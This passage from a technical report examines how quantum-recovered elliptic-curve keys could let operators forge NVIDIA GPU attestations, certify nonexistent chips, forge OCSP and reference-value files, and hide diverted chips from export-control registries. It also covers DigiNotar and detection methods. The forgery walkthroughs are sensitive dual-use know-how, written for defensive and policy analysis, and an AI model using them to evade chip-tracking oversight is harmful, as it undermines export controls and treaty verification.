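The false certificates included 187 with names such as "VeriSign Root CA". Fox-IT wrote in its interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), that it had reason to believe these were ordinary certificates and not real CA certificates. A certificate's key can certify others only if the certificate has the CA flag, regardless of the name it contains.

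On July 19 a routine test found certificates that did not match DigiNotar's administrative records. The company revoked the false certificates it could find and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the incident. It had missed a certificate that covered Google's websites because the CA system had no record of its serial number.

Heavy use of that certificate began on August 4, when an attacker intercepted the connections of Google users in Iran. Browsers checked the certificate with DigiNotar's status service, which returned "good" 654,313 times to 298,140 internet addresses between July 30 and August 29. Hoogstraaten and colleagues explain that this was the standard response for a serial number the service had no record of.

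A customer of an Iranian internet provider exposed the attack on August 28, when he posted on a Google forum that the Chrome browser had warned him about the certificate. Chrome applied an extra check, known as pinning, to Google's certificates. It had a built-in list of the keys it would accept for Google's sites, so it warned him even though DigiNotar's signature was valid.

DigiNotar revoked the certificate on August 29. On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, it changed the status service to return "revoked" for any number missing from its records. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company on September 3, and most of the browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20.

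The stricter status service could not have caught every forgery. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the CA software might be able to copy an existing certificate, including its serial number and dates, and change only the public key and its identifier. The service would have found the original in its records and answered "good" for the copy. They concluded that nobody could still rely on the authenticity of any certificate from the affected authorities.

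A forger with a recovered CA key would be harder to notice than DigiNotar's intruder, who left traces on the company's servers. The forger would sign certificates on a private computer, so a test like the one on July 19 would find nothing wrong with the manufacturer's records. The manufacturer might still notice status requests for serial numbers it never issued, as Fox-IT's monitoring was set up to do at DigiNotar. Prins warned that a thorough attacker could avoid this detection. The forger could do so by using genuine serial numbers, as long as there were too few requests to attract attention.

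### Forged revocation answers

A forger who controls the verifier's network connection can answer in place of a status service that would reject the forged certificate. Santesson and colleagues allow three kinds of signer for status answers: the CA that issued the certificate, a service that holds a specially marked certificate from that CA, and a service the verifier has chosen to trust directly. Someone with the CA's key can sign answers as the CA or issue the specially marked certificate to their own service.

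A host machine's operator is well placed to forge an answer about a certificate's status when the verifier runs inside the customer's virtual machine, because the verifier's requests pass through the host. The operator's software intercepts a request, writes an answer containing "good", the current time and the request's nonce, and signs it with the CA's key. The answer passes the verifier's checks because it concerns the right certificate, is recent, has the matching nonce and carries a valid signature from an authorized signer.

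The verifier may be unable to check whether the false service's own certificate is still valid. A CA can mark such a certificate to tell verifiers that they need not check it for revocation. Santesson and colleagues warn that losing the key behind a marked certificate is as serious as losing a CA's key for signing revocation lists, at least until the certificate expires. In September 2011, a participant in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, a discussion on an Electronic Frontier Foundation mailing list, predicted that attackers would create marked certificates with long validity periods. Verifiers could then no longer rely on OCSP.

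The level of the recovered key limits which status answers the forger can sign. A provisioning CA's key can sign "good" for chips, but the model CA is responsible for the provisioning CA's status. If NVIDIA revokes the provisioning CA, a forger who has only that CA's key cannot sign an answer that lists the CA as "good". A forger with the root key can sign an answer for a model CA, or create new authorities at both lower levels and sign answers for them too. The root cannot be revoked by a higher authority because there is none.

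Without the higher key, the forger could still try replaying a "good" answer from before the revocation. This fails if the verifier requires a matching nonce. Under the profile by Ito and colleagues, however, a verifier is supposed to rely on the answer's dates if the nonce is missing, rather than reject the answer for that reason alone. In NVIDIA's sample, each answer is valid for one day, so a verifier that followed the profile could accept an outdated "good" for up to a day after the revocation.

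A CA's key may not be enough if the verifier connects to the status service over TLS, because the forger would also have to impersonate the service's website. If the verifier accepts only one particular service's key, the forger would have to recover that key separately. Host operators also cannot intercept the requests if verification takes place at NVIDIA, as it normally does when a customer uses Intel's attestation service. The customer should therefore find out where the verifier runs and how it reaches the status service.

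### Forged reference values

Someone who recovered the separate key that signs the reference values could make bad firmware pass attestation even though the chip reported it accurately.

Suppose an operator runs altered firmware on a GPU. The GPU measures the firmware, gets hash A and signs an accurate report, but NVIDIA's reference file permits only hash B. The operator writes a new reference file that permits A and signs it with the reference-value key. If the verifier receives this file, it finds that the hashes match and accepts the GPU.

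The verifier checks the file's signature, certificate chain, format and version, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. The driver and the VBIOS have separate files, which must not both supply an active measurement for the same position in the report. The operator can pass all of these checks by copying the genuine file, replacing B with A and signing the result.

The key of a CA higher in this chain is more useful to a forger than the key that signs the files. If NVIDIA has revoked the certificate behind an old firmware release's reference file, a forger with the CA's key can issue a new certificate and sign the old hashes again. But the GPU still reports the old version number, so a customer who requires a newer version will reject it.

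An intermediate CA in this chain also certified the revocation service in NVIDIA's sample. Someone with that CA's key could therefore certify both a false signer of reference values and a revocation service that returns "good" when the verifier checks that signer's status.

The operator still has to get the forged file to the verifier, which normally downloads reference values from NVIDIA. The operator could intercept the download or change a copy the customer has stored. One file then works for every GPU with the same altered firmware, and the operator doesn't need any of the GPUs' private keys. The customer's encrypted session works normally because a genuine GPU is at the other end. The forged file cannot make an emulated chip pass, since the report still needs a signature that leads back to the root of the chip's certificate chain.

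Someone with the same key could also make healthy GPUs fail attestation by distributing a file with a hash that no approved firmware produces. Unlike a forged attestation report, either kind of forged file leaves evidence, because anyone who also obtains NVIDIA's genuine file can see that both are validly signed but give different hashes for the same firmware version.

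## Comparing a device key with an authority key in a chip registry

How valuable a certificate authority's key is to an attacker, compared with a single chip's device identity key, depends on what the verifier already knows about the chips. This matters in practice because the United States is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported AI chips, and researchers have proposed similar checks for international agreements on AI.

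### Chip tracking in December 2026

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers keep getting around the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity.

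The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require either location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sold abroad, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Act is not law as of December 5, 2026. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico describing his support as a first. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire expects Congress to pass three export-control measures by the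 end of the year. China objected in July, when lawmakers moved to put the three bills into the defense package, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

The Chip Security Act may not require chips to sign anything. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version would require the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad, so that smuggling could be reliably detected. The department could choose from about four kinds of mechanism, including on-site audits and location checks that time a chip's replies. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, because a dishonest operator would have time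 to prepare for them.

The same text limits the requirement to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. If the department chooses a signature-based method, it will therefore probably start with the keys already in chips. On NVIDIA's products these appear to be elliptic-curve keys, which a quantum computer could recover.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.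 Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but NVIDIA already has software that does part of the tracking.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA first presented Fleet Intelligence as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and stated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that NVIDIA announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to use the software. Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA also plans to continue visiting customers' sites to check that its products are still there.

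A program on each host machine collects data about the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA. For attestation, the program forwards the GPU's signed report to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA runs these checks daily or on demand, but only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, without attestation.

The operator controls the machine that runs the program and could alter anything the program sends except the GPU's signed report. The announcement describes checks on the signature and the measurements but doesn't mention comparing each chip's key with a stored public key. Anyone planning to rely on Fleet Intelligence as a registry should ask NVIDIA whether it makes that comparison.

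### The CSET report and treaty proposals

*Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five ways to establish where a chip is: physical inspections, inspections by mail or by video, inventory software and geolocation. It assesses whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only physical inspection and ping-based location verification meet all four criteria. Ping-based verification measures how long a signal takes to travel from a chip to trusted servers and back. The other methods fall short on security, and some also fall short on accuracy or verifiability.

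The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement and says ping-based verification has serious limitations.

Key recovery could reverse that comparison, because a clone at the declared site can answer the ping, but an inspector who looks in the rack will notice that the chip is missing.

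*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes combining timed replies with a centralized chip registry. It describes a software-only version as feasible and relatively cheap. A regulator would use the registry to know which chips to expect, and the reply times to check whether each one was close enough when it answered.

Proposals for verifying international agreements, such as Scher and Thiergart's, use chip identities in much the same way. A country declares its chips and their locations, and the other parties check the declaration. Treaties raise a problem that export controls do not, because the authority that certifies the chips may be a company in a signatory country. That company already has the authority's private key, so it could certify nonexistent chips without a quantum computer. The other countries would therefore want a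 registry that does not depend on the company's signature.

### A registry with 2,000 missing chips

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips at one site and a government keeps a registry of them. The company secretly sends 2,000 of them abroad and needs them to appear to still be at the site. Every day, the government's verifier requests an attestation from each chip, and nearby servers time the replies, so a reply from another continent would arrive too late to pass.

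If the verifier did not time the responses, the company would not have to forge anything, because the 2,000 chips could send genuine responses over the internet from wherever they were. Because the verifier does time them, the company needs a machine at the original site to respond for the chips using private keys that the verifier will accept, and one ordinary server could sign for all 2,000.

Before moving the chips, the company saved their certificates. It also has access to a quantum computer. Which keys it needs to recover depends on how the verifier uses the registry.

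#### Accepting any genuine chip

The simplest verifier checks that every certificate chain ends at the manufacturer's root and compares the number of successful attestations with a registry that records only the expected total, 100,000. If it does not check for repeated certificates, the company can defeat it without recovering a key by having 2,000 of the chips still at the site attest twice each.

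A more careful verifier counts distinct chips. It should do this by counting device identity certificates rather than the attestation certificates below them, because one device identity key can certify any number of attestation keys. To reach 100,000 under this count, the company needs 2,000 additional identities.

With one recovered provisioning CA key, the company can create identities for chips that don't exist. It generates 2,000 key pairs on a laptop, signs a device certificate for each, and has its server answer 2,000 more requests a day. The invented chips need not resemble the missing ones because the verifier has no list to compare them with.

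#### Checking serial numbers

A verifier with a list of the 100,000 serial numbers would reject those invented chips because their 2,000 serial numbers are not on it. The verifier also requires an attestation for every listed number, so it would find that 2,000 were missing.

The company can correct this without recovering another key. It already knows the missing chips' serial numbers, so it uses the CA's key to sign a second certificate for each chip, containing its genuine number and a new public key. The verifier finds every number on its list and a valid signature on every certificate.

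If the 2,000 chips came from several provisioning CAs, one provisioning key would not cover them all. The company could instead recover a single key, the model CA's, and use it to certify substitute provisioning CAs under the original names. If the verifier also stored the genuine provisioning CAs' public keys, the company would have to recover the key of each provisioning CA, so four CAs would require four recoveries, still far fewer than 2,000.

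The serial-number check fails because the verifier relies on the certificate to link the number to a key. The registry lists the serial numbers of chips the manufacturer made, but does not record which public key belongs to each chip.

#### Checking each chip's public key

The strictest verifier stores the public key from each chip's original device certificate. When an attestation arrives, the verifier looks up the chip in the registry and compares the stored key with the public key in the attestation's certificate.

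This example uses the toy elliptic curve *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2 modulo 17, with the starting point *G* = (5, 1). Suppose a missing chip has the private key 7, so the registry contains its public key 7*G* = (0, 6). The company doesn't know the chip's private key, so it picks 3 as a new one, calculates 3*G* = (10, 6) and uses the CA's key to sign a second certificate with the right serial number and the public key (10, 6). A verifier that checks only serial numbers accepts this certificate, but one with the registered public key rejects it because (10, 6) doesn't match (0, 6).

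The company has to recover the private key of every chip it wants to impersonate, which means 2,000 separate computations. If it put (0, 6) in the second certificate, the verifier would accept the certificate, but the company would still have to sign with the private key 7, which it cannot derive from the CA's key. Recovering the root's key would not help either.

| What the registry contains | One recovered authority key | One recovered device key |
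|---|---|---|
| The number of chips | Can hide all 2,000 missing chips | Hides one |
| Serial numbers | Can hide all 2,000 missing chips | Hides one |
| Public keys | Hides none | Hides one |

### The time needed for 2,000 keys

Alice & Bob estimate that recovering one 256-bit key would take about 62 minutes. At that rate, one machine would need about 86 days to recover 2,000 keys. The fast version of the neutral-atom design by Cain and colleagues would take 10 days per key, or about 55 years for all 2,000.

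These rates are for 256-bit curves. NVIDIA's published certificates use P-384, which requires about 3.4 times as many operations per key. The table applies that factor to each estimate and assumes one machine running continuously.

| Estimate | One 256-bit key | 2,000 keys of 256 bits | 2,000 keys on P-384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | 18 minutes | 25 days | About 85 days |
| Alice & Bob | 62 minutes | 86 days | About 290 days |
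| Cain and colleagues, fast version | 10 days | 55 years | About 190 years |
| Häner and colleagues | 41 days on average | About 220 years | About 760 years |

An attacker could divide the work among several machines, and 55 of the neutral-atom machines would recover 2,000 256-bit keys in about a year. Attacking many keys together could also save some operations. But the company would need only one run, of 62 minutes or 10 days, to recover an authority's key on a 256-bit curve, whether it wanted to hide 2,000 chips or 50,000.

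The time per key also limits how quickly the company can move chips. The verifier checks every chip daily, so a chip removed before its key was recovered would be missing from the next day's results. At 62 minutes per key, the company could remove about 23 chips a day. At 10 days per key, it could remove 36 in a year and about 180 in five years, less than 0.2 percent of the registry. But it could start recovering keys as soon as it received the chips, and keep the recovered keys until it wanted to use them.

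The public-key registry would give a regulator a strong defense against large diversions if the machine recovers keys slowly, but would only delay them by a few months if it recovers keys quickly. In either case, the registry does not prevent the company from hiding one or two chips.

New discoveries could shorten the delay further. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on December 2 the NSA said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing encryption at risk. The NSA did not name the affected algorithms. In a joint statement with two other government bodies, it also said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (*Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries*, TechSpot, 2026). These statements do not show that elliptic-curve keys have become easier to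 recover. If a discovery cut the time to one minute per key, recovering 2,000 keys would take about 33 hours.

The chance that an inspection finds a missing chip does not depend on these rates. If inspectors checked 150 of the 100,000 slots at random, they would have about a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one that should contain a missing chip, even if the company had recovered all 2,000 keys.

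### Filling and protecting a public-key registry

A public-key registry needs little storage. A P-384 public key takes 97 bytes in its usual uncompressed form, so 100,000 keys fit in about 10 megabytes. Making sure that the right keys get into the registry and stay there is harder.

The registry should contain the device identity key, because an H100's attestation key changes whenever the chip's measured firmware does. AMD and Intel processors are less convenient to register because their certified keys change with security updates, so each processor would need a new entry after each update. If the registry accepted any new key with a valid certificate, a forger who had recovered the authority's key could wait for an update and then register false keys for all 2,000 processors.

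The same problem arises when the government first fills the registry. If it records the public key from each chip's first attestation, a company that already has the authority's key can register 2,000 keys generated on a laptop. Every later check will succeed because the verifier compares the false keys with themselves. The government can avoid this by getting the keys from the manufacturer's production records. Under a treaty, inspectors from both sides could record the keys while physically present with the chips.

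Chips fail, so an operator has to be able to report a broken chip and register a replacement. A forger with the authority's key could also exploit this process by reporting 2,000 working chips as broken, sending them abroad, and registering invented chips in their place. The registry's keeper should therefore confirm each replacement's public key with the manufacturer, and preferably collect the broken chip.

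The registry also needs protection. If the government distributes it as a file with an elliptic-curve signature, a forger who recovers the signing key can replace 2,000 public keys in the file and sign the new version. This would again require only one key recovery, although the forger would also have to get the false file to the verifier. The verifier can avoid this weakness by keeping its own copy of the registry on a secure machine, or the government can avoid it by signing the file with a post-quantum scheme.

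TechSpot reports that Anthropic's AI found a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a standard post-quantum signature scheme. The proposed attack is slower than existing attacks at the key sizes now in use, and Anthropic still recommends ML-DSA. LMS, a hash-based scheme, does not rely on that mathematics and would suit a registry that changes only once a day.

### Whether the root key is the greater prize

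People commonly rank keys by their place in the certificate chain, with the root as the most valuable. This ranking makes sense for conventional security. A quantum computer seems at first to strengthen the case for it, because it can recover the root's key as easily as a chip's when both use the same elliptic curve.

The ranking is correct when the verifier relies only on the certificate chain to connect a key with a chip. This includes the verifier that checks serial numbers, because its registry does not contain the keys. Even then, the forger may not need the root key. The company in the example could hide all 2,000 chips with the model CA's key, so the root key's ability to certify other models would not help it.

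If a registry lists the chips' public keys, a device key is more useful to a forger than the root's key. Each device key can hide one missing chip. The root's key can hide none because it cannot produce an acceptable attestation, so a forger who recovered it first would have wasted the machine's time.

The choice of key also depends on how many chips the forger wants to impersonate. Impersonating one particular GPU, perhaps to steal the model weights that a customer sends to it, takes a single recovery with either key, but the device key is the better choice because it works against all three verifiers, including one that compares public keys. In AMD's chain, an authority's key takes about 170 times as long to recover as a processor's. A forger who wanted to impersonate fewer than about 170 processors would therefore finish sooner by recovering the processors' own keys, even if the verifier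 trusted any valid chain.

A device key is also safer for a forger who doesn't know whether a government or manufacturer has kept the original public keys. If either has, 2,000 certificates signed with an authority key would fail a comparison with those keys and expose the fraud on its first day. A clone with a recovered device key avoids this risk because it presents the chip's original certificate.

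The table compares the two recoveries for the 2,000 missing chips, using the 256-bit rates.

| | One authority key | Device keys |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forgeries | As many as the forger wants | One chip per recovered key |
| Cost on one machine | One run: 62 minutes or 10 days | 2,000 runs: about 86 days or 55 years |
| Visibility | The manufacturer's records lack the invented serial number, or show a different public key for a genuine one | The certificate is genuine, but the real chip may also attest from somewhere else |
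| Registry that resists it | Public keys, recorded from a source other than the certificates | None for a single chip; public keys prevent a shortcut for many |

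## Telling forged attestations from genuine ones

A signature made with a recovered key passes verification like any other, so a verifier who suspects key recovery needs evidence beyond the signature. Manufacturers' records, attestations seen by other verifiers, the chip's speed and a visit to the data center can all help. Each of these checks misses some forgeries and can wrongly flag an honest operator.

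### Public keys recorded at manufacture

The most direct check is to look up the chip's public key in a registry of the keys that the manufacturer recorded when it made the chips. This exposes invented chips and second certificates for real ones, but not clones or false measurements signed with a chip's own recovered key.

False alarms usually come from bad records. A manufacturer may leave a batch out of its file, or a repair shop may swap a board without reporting it. Recording the H100's attestation keys by mistake would make every chip look forged after its next firmware update.

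A verifier can also compare attestation keys. If a chip's attestation key depends only on the fused secret and firmware measurements that Gu and colleagues describe, it stays the same until the firmware changes. If a forger uses the device identity key to certify a new attestation key, a verifier that keeps old certificates could find two attestation keys for the same chip and firmware version.

The forger can avoid a mismatch by also recovering the genuine attestation key, which takes another run of the quantum computer, or by claiming a firmware version that the verifier has never seen on that chip. Before treating a mismatch as proof of forgery, the verifier should ask NVIDIA whether the key depends on anything else.

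### One identity in two places

Suppose verifiers in Ohio and Singapore, about 15,000 kilometers apart, each receive a reply signed with the same chip's key within 5 milliseconds of sending a challenge, so that the chip appears to be within 500 kilometers of both. If both replies arrive in the same minute, two machines hold the key, but if they arrive a week apart, someone may have moved the chip.

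Only fast replies are evidence of location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* points out that a host can add delay but cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows.

Conflicting attestations can also reveal a cloned key. If attestations signed with one chip's key list June's firmware in the morning, March's at noon and June's again in the afternoon, two machines may be using that key. An operator testing an older release could produce the same pattern, so it warrants investigation but doesn't prove cloning.

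The check works only if verifiers share their records and the original chip attests to one of those verifiers. A company that diverts chips can keep them from attesting, and a burned-out chip can't attest at all. The check also misses false measurements signed at the same location as the real chip, because verifiers see only one location.

The topology study shows how a false alarm can arise. Its researchers timed replies from a rented B200 GPU to 169 public measurement probes. One probe recorded a reply in under a millisecond, which was physically impossible at the distance of its registered position, so that position was evidently wrong. If the researchers had trusted it, the reading would have put the GPU in two places. They discarded the reading because the other 168 probes agreed on a position within 44 kilometers of the claimed data center.

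For cloud machines, *Proof of Cloud* suggests recording each new attestation key in a public log so that verifiers can look for duplicates. The keys belong to virtual TPMs, which are software versions of the security chip. Several virtual machines on one host may legitimately share a key, and a virtual TPM can move to another host with its virtual machine. Either would look like cloning to a verifier who didn't know about it.

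### More identities than chips

A manufacturer knows how many chips of each model it has sold, and verifiers can count the distinct device identity keys they have seen in attestations for that model. If the manufacturer has sold 400,000 chips and verifiers have seen 401,500 keys, at least 1,500 of the keys are false, but verifiers cannot tell which ones from the count alone.

Chips that never attest make this check much weaker. If only 280,000 of the 400,000 chips sold have ever attested, a forger could add 120,000 invented chips before the total exceeded sales. Counting within smaller groups works better. If a company bought 10,000 chips but presents 10,200 identities, the extra 200 need an explanation, however many chips elsewhere never attest. The manufacturer can also count identities separately for each provisioning CA, since it knows how many certificates each one signed.

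Clones and false measurements add no identities, so counting identities doesn't detect them. Warranty replacements can cause false alarms. If a chip attests in January and fails in March, and its replacement attests in April, the count includes both. If the manufacturer's sales figure omits replacements and 2 percent of the 400,000 chips need one, the count will be up to 8,000 too high.

A list of public keys is a stronger check than a count, but a count requires only two totals, which a manufacturer might share even if it refused to disclose which chips went to which customer.

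### Calculations against the clock

A verifier can use speed to tell an emulator from a real chip. The verifier could have the chip fill its memory with unpredictable data and then hash 70 gigabytes of it by a deadline that an emulator on an ordinary computer could not meet.

*SAGE*, published in 2023 by researchers at ETH Zürich and KAUST, applied timing to NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100. Its purpose was to show that a GPU was running unaltered code, without relying on any secret inside the GPU. It works as follows:

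1. A trusted program in an SGX enclave on the host's processor loads a checksum program onto the GPU and sends a random challenge.
2. The GPU calculates a checksum over the program's own code. The challenge and the intermediate results determine which part it reads next, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The trusted program times the reply and calculates the same checksum for itself.
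4. If the answer is right and arrived in time, the two sides agree on a secret key for the work that follows.

To hide, malicious code would have to intercept reads of the altered memory and supply the original contents, which takes extra instructions and therefore time. The checksum program keeps all 108 of the A100's processor units busy, leaving no spare capacity to run those instructions.

The calculation took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. The researchers set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. When they added one do-nothing instruction to the program's loop, the minimum time rose to 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit. About 0.5 percent of honest runs would also exceed the limit, and the verifier would repeat those.

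Checking the answer took 21.6 seconds on an AMD processor and 102 seconds on an Intel one, far longer than producing it. The researchers also tried code that modifies itself while running, which protects against attacks that use a copy of the checksum program. That version used only 75 percent of the GPU's capacity, which would make added instructions harder to notice.

A recovered GPU key does not help anyone forge the checksum. However, a remote customer learns the result from the SGX enclave, which is authenticated with Intel's attestation keys. Someone who recovered one of those keys could report a successful test that never took place. A quantum computer could also break the Diffie-Hellman exchange that produces the secret key in the last step.

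*SAGE* assumes the GPU's hardware and firmware are trustworthy. It does not identify individual GPUs, because any A100 gives the same answer at the same speed. It can therefore detect an emulator, but not a clone backed by another A100 or a false report about firmware.

A faster GPU could also hide the time needed to contact a distant machine. A GPU that was 10 percent faster would finish the half-second calculation 49 milliseconds early, enough time for a signal to travel to a machine 4,900 kilometers away and back. The researchers' remedy is to adjust the length of the calculation until any such trip shows up in the timing. This is practical because their verifier sits in the same computer as the GPU. A verifier in another city has to allow for ordinary network delays, which gives a forger more time.

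Later work has gone in two directions, one of which uses no secret keys. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly scans a small ARM computer's 192 kilobytes of fast memory, forcing any malware to move in and out of slower storage. After 500 passes, or about 10 seconds, the delay is long enough to detect even a single malicious instruction. The method is meant to withstand an attacker with a quantum computer, but the verifier must physically possess the device, so it would suit an inspector better than a remote customer. The prototype is not for GPUs.

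Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. They combine hash puzzles, large matrix multiplications, long calculations that cannot be split into parallel parts, and a test of whether data is in the GPU's own memory. The verifier averages the reply times over many rounds and compares the average with a limit. They present the results as indications of what a GPU is doing, not as proof.

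For an inventory, the verifier should challenge every chip at the same time, so that identities sharing one GPU slow each other down. If the verifier challenged them one after another, the same GPU could answer for all of them. A false alarm would typically be a real GPU that replied late because it was hot or busy with a customer's work.

### Physical differences between chips

A timed calculation can show that some GPU is present. Small differences from manufacturing might show which one.

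The topology study measures how long each of a GPU's processor units takes to reach different parts of memory. On an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, the timings varied by a median of only 0.09 clock cycles. The pattern of timings also differs between GPU models. A B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, and reaching memory across the join takes about 30 extra cycles, while the older V100's timings show no such division. An attacker could not easily pass off a V100 as a B200.

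Recognizing one unit among many of the same model is harder, and the study compared different products. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) told two GPUs of the same model apart every time, but two is a very small sample. An operator who had recorded a chip's fixed pattern could also send the recording after the chip was gone.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) addresses the recording problem. The paper's program has a GPU's processor units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. The verifier supplies a number, called a seed, that changes the delays in the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The manufacturer or a regulator would record fingerprints for many secret seeds before the chip is sold, and the verifier would later use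 each seed once.

In a test with 24 H200 GPUs, two seeds and ten runs for each combination of GPU and seed, a single new fingerprint identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100 percent. If single runs kept that 1.2 percent error rate in a registry of 100,000 chips, checking every chip once a day would raise about 1,200 false alarms a day. Tee and Happel expect larger registries to need more fingerprints per chip, and they have not yet tested whether fingerprints survive shipping, restarts and temperature changes.

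Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which makes the method hard to combine with a location check. An operator who made the program 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide that the chip is 2,900 kilometers away. The method also fails if someone can simulate the chip well enough to predict its answers. Nobody has shown that such a simulation is impossible, but a quantum computer that recovers keys would not provide one. If these problems can be solved, fingerprints would expose clones, emulators and invented chips, but not false measurements, because the real chip would still be there to run the program.

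### Machines tied to a known data center

*Proof of Cloud* pairs a virtual machine's report with one from the data center's TPM and relies on the data center's owner to certify that TPM. It assumes that a large provider would not tamper with its own hardware, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh the gain.

On a server whose host software the provider does not control, the process has four steps:

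1. At startup, an Intel feature records hashes of the host's software in the physical TPM.
2. The host creates a virtual TPM with an attestation key that works only while those hashes have approved values. The physical TPM signs a statement that identifies the key.
3. The protected virtual machine includes a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its own report.
4. The verifier checks both reports and their certificate chains, and confirms that the hashes agree.

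Two servers with the same software produce the same startup hashes, so identifying a particular server requires the TPM's certificate. Virtualization systems record startup in different ways, so a genuine server can fail the hash comparison.

The design relies on three kinds of key that a quantum computer might recover: the processor's, the TPM's, and the key of the provider's authority that certifies TPMs. A forger with the processor's key and either of the others could use a laptop to sign both reports. The restriction in step 2 would not prevent this, because it limits what the TPM does with its key and has no effect on a copy.

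A forger who can rent an honest server in the same data center may need only the processor's key. The forger obtains a genuine TPM report from that server and writes matching hashes into a forged processor report. A list pairing processors with TPMs would not help if the forger had recovered the key of the rented server's own processor. The extra network round trip to the data center could still reveal the forgery if the verifier measured the reply time closely.

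*Mind the Gap* (2026), by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, two of the system's designers, compares the system with Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement. In Intel's scheme, the provider signs a statement that a machine with a particular identifier is in its inventory. The hardware puts that identifier in every attestation report, and the verifier checks that it matches the one in the statement. Intel's scheme is simpler, but it does not check the host's software and offers less protection against key recovery. Someone who recovered an endorsed machine's key could sign forged reports containing that machine's identifier, which would match the provider's genuine statement.

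Both systems describe a machine at one point in time. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that someone could remove an endorsed machine from the data center, and it would keep passing until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. They suggest that future chips generate their root keys from physical differences in the silicon. These keys would be harder to steal from the chip, but if they were still elliptic-curve keys, an attacker could compute the private key from a certificate just as easily.

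Intel had not released the tools for its scheme when a developer at Ritual wrote *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* in 2026. The post describes an industry alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, that plans three levels of checking. At that time only the first level was operating, and it uses human witnesses to confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine. A quantum computer cannot forge the witnesses' observations, but this method is too slow for large fleets.

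### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip. Suppose an operator claims 10,000 chips, and 2 percent of them, or 200, are absent. Inspectors choose 150 at random from the list of claimed chips. The chance that the first is present is 9,800 in 10,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 9,799 in 9,999, and so on. The chance that all 150 are present is the product:

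(9,800 / 10,000) × (9,799 / 9,999) × … × (9,651 / 9,851) ≈ 0.047

The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one absent chip.

The result depends mainly on the proportion of chips that are absent and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. If only 20 of the 10,000 were absent, a sample of 150 would include at least one of them 26 percent of the time, and inspectors would have to check about 1,390 chips to reach 95 percent. Four visits with a new sample of 150 each time would raise the 26 percent to about 70 percent.

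If inspectors find a slot empty when the operator has been presenting attestations for it, those attestations came from an emulator. Finding a GPU in the slot proves less, because the operator could have put any GPU there. To identify it, inspectors can connect it to their own computer and request an attestation. If the GPU's public key differs from the one the operator has been presenting for that slot, the operator has been using a cloned or invented identity.

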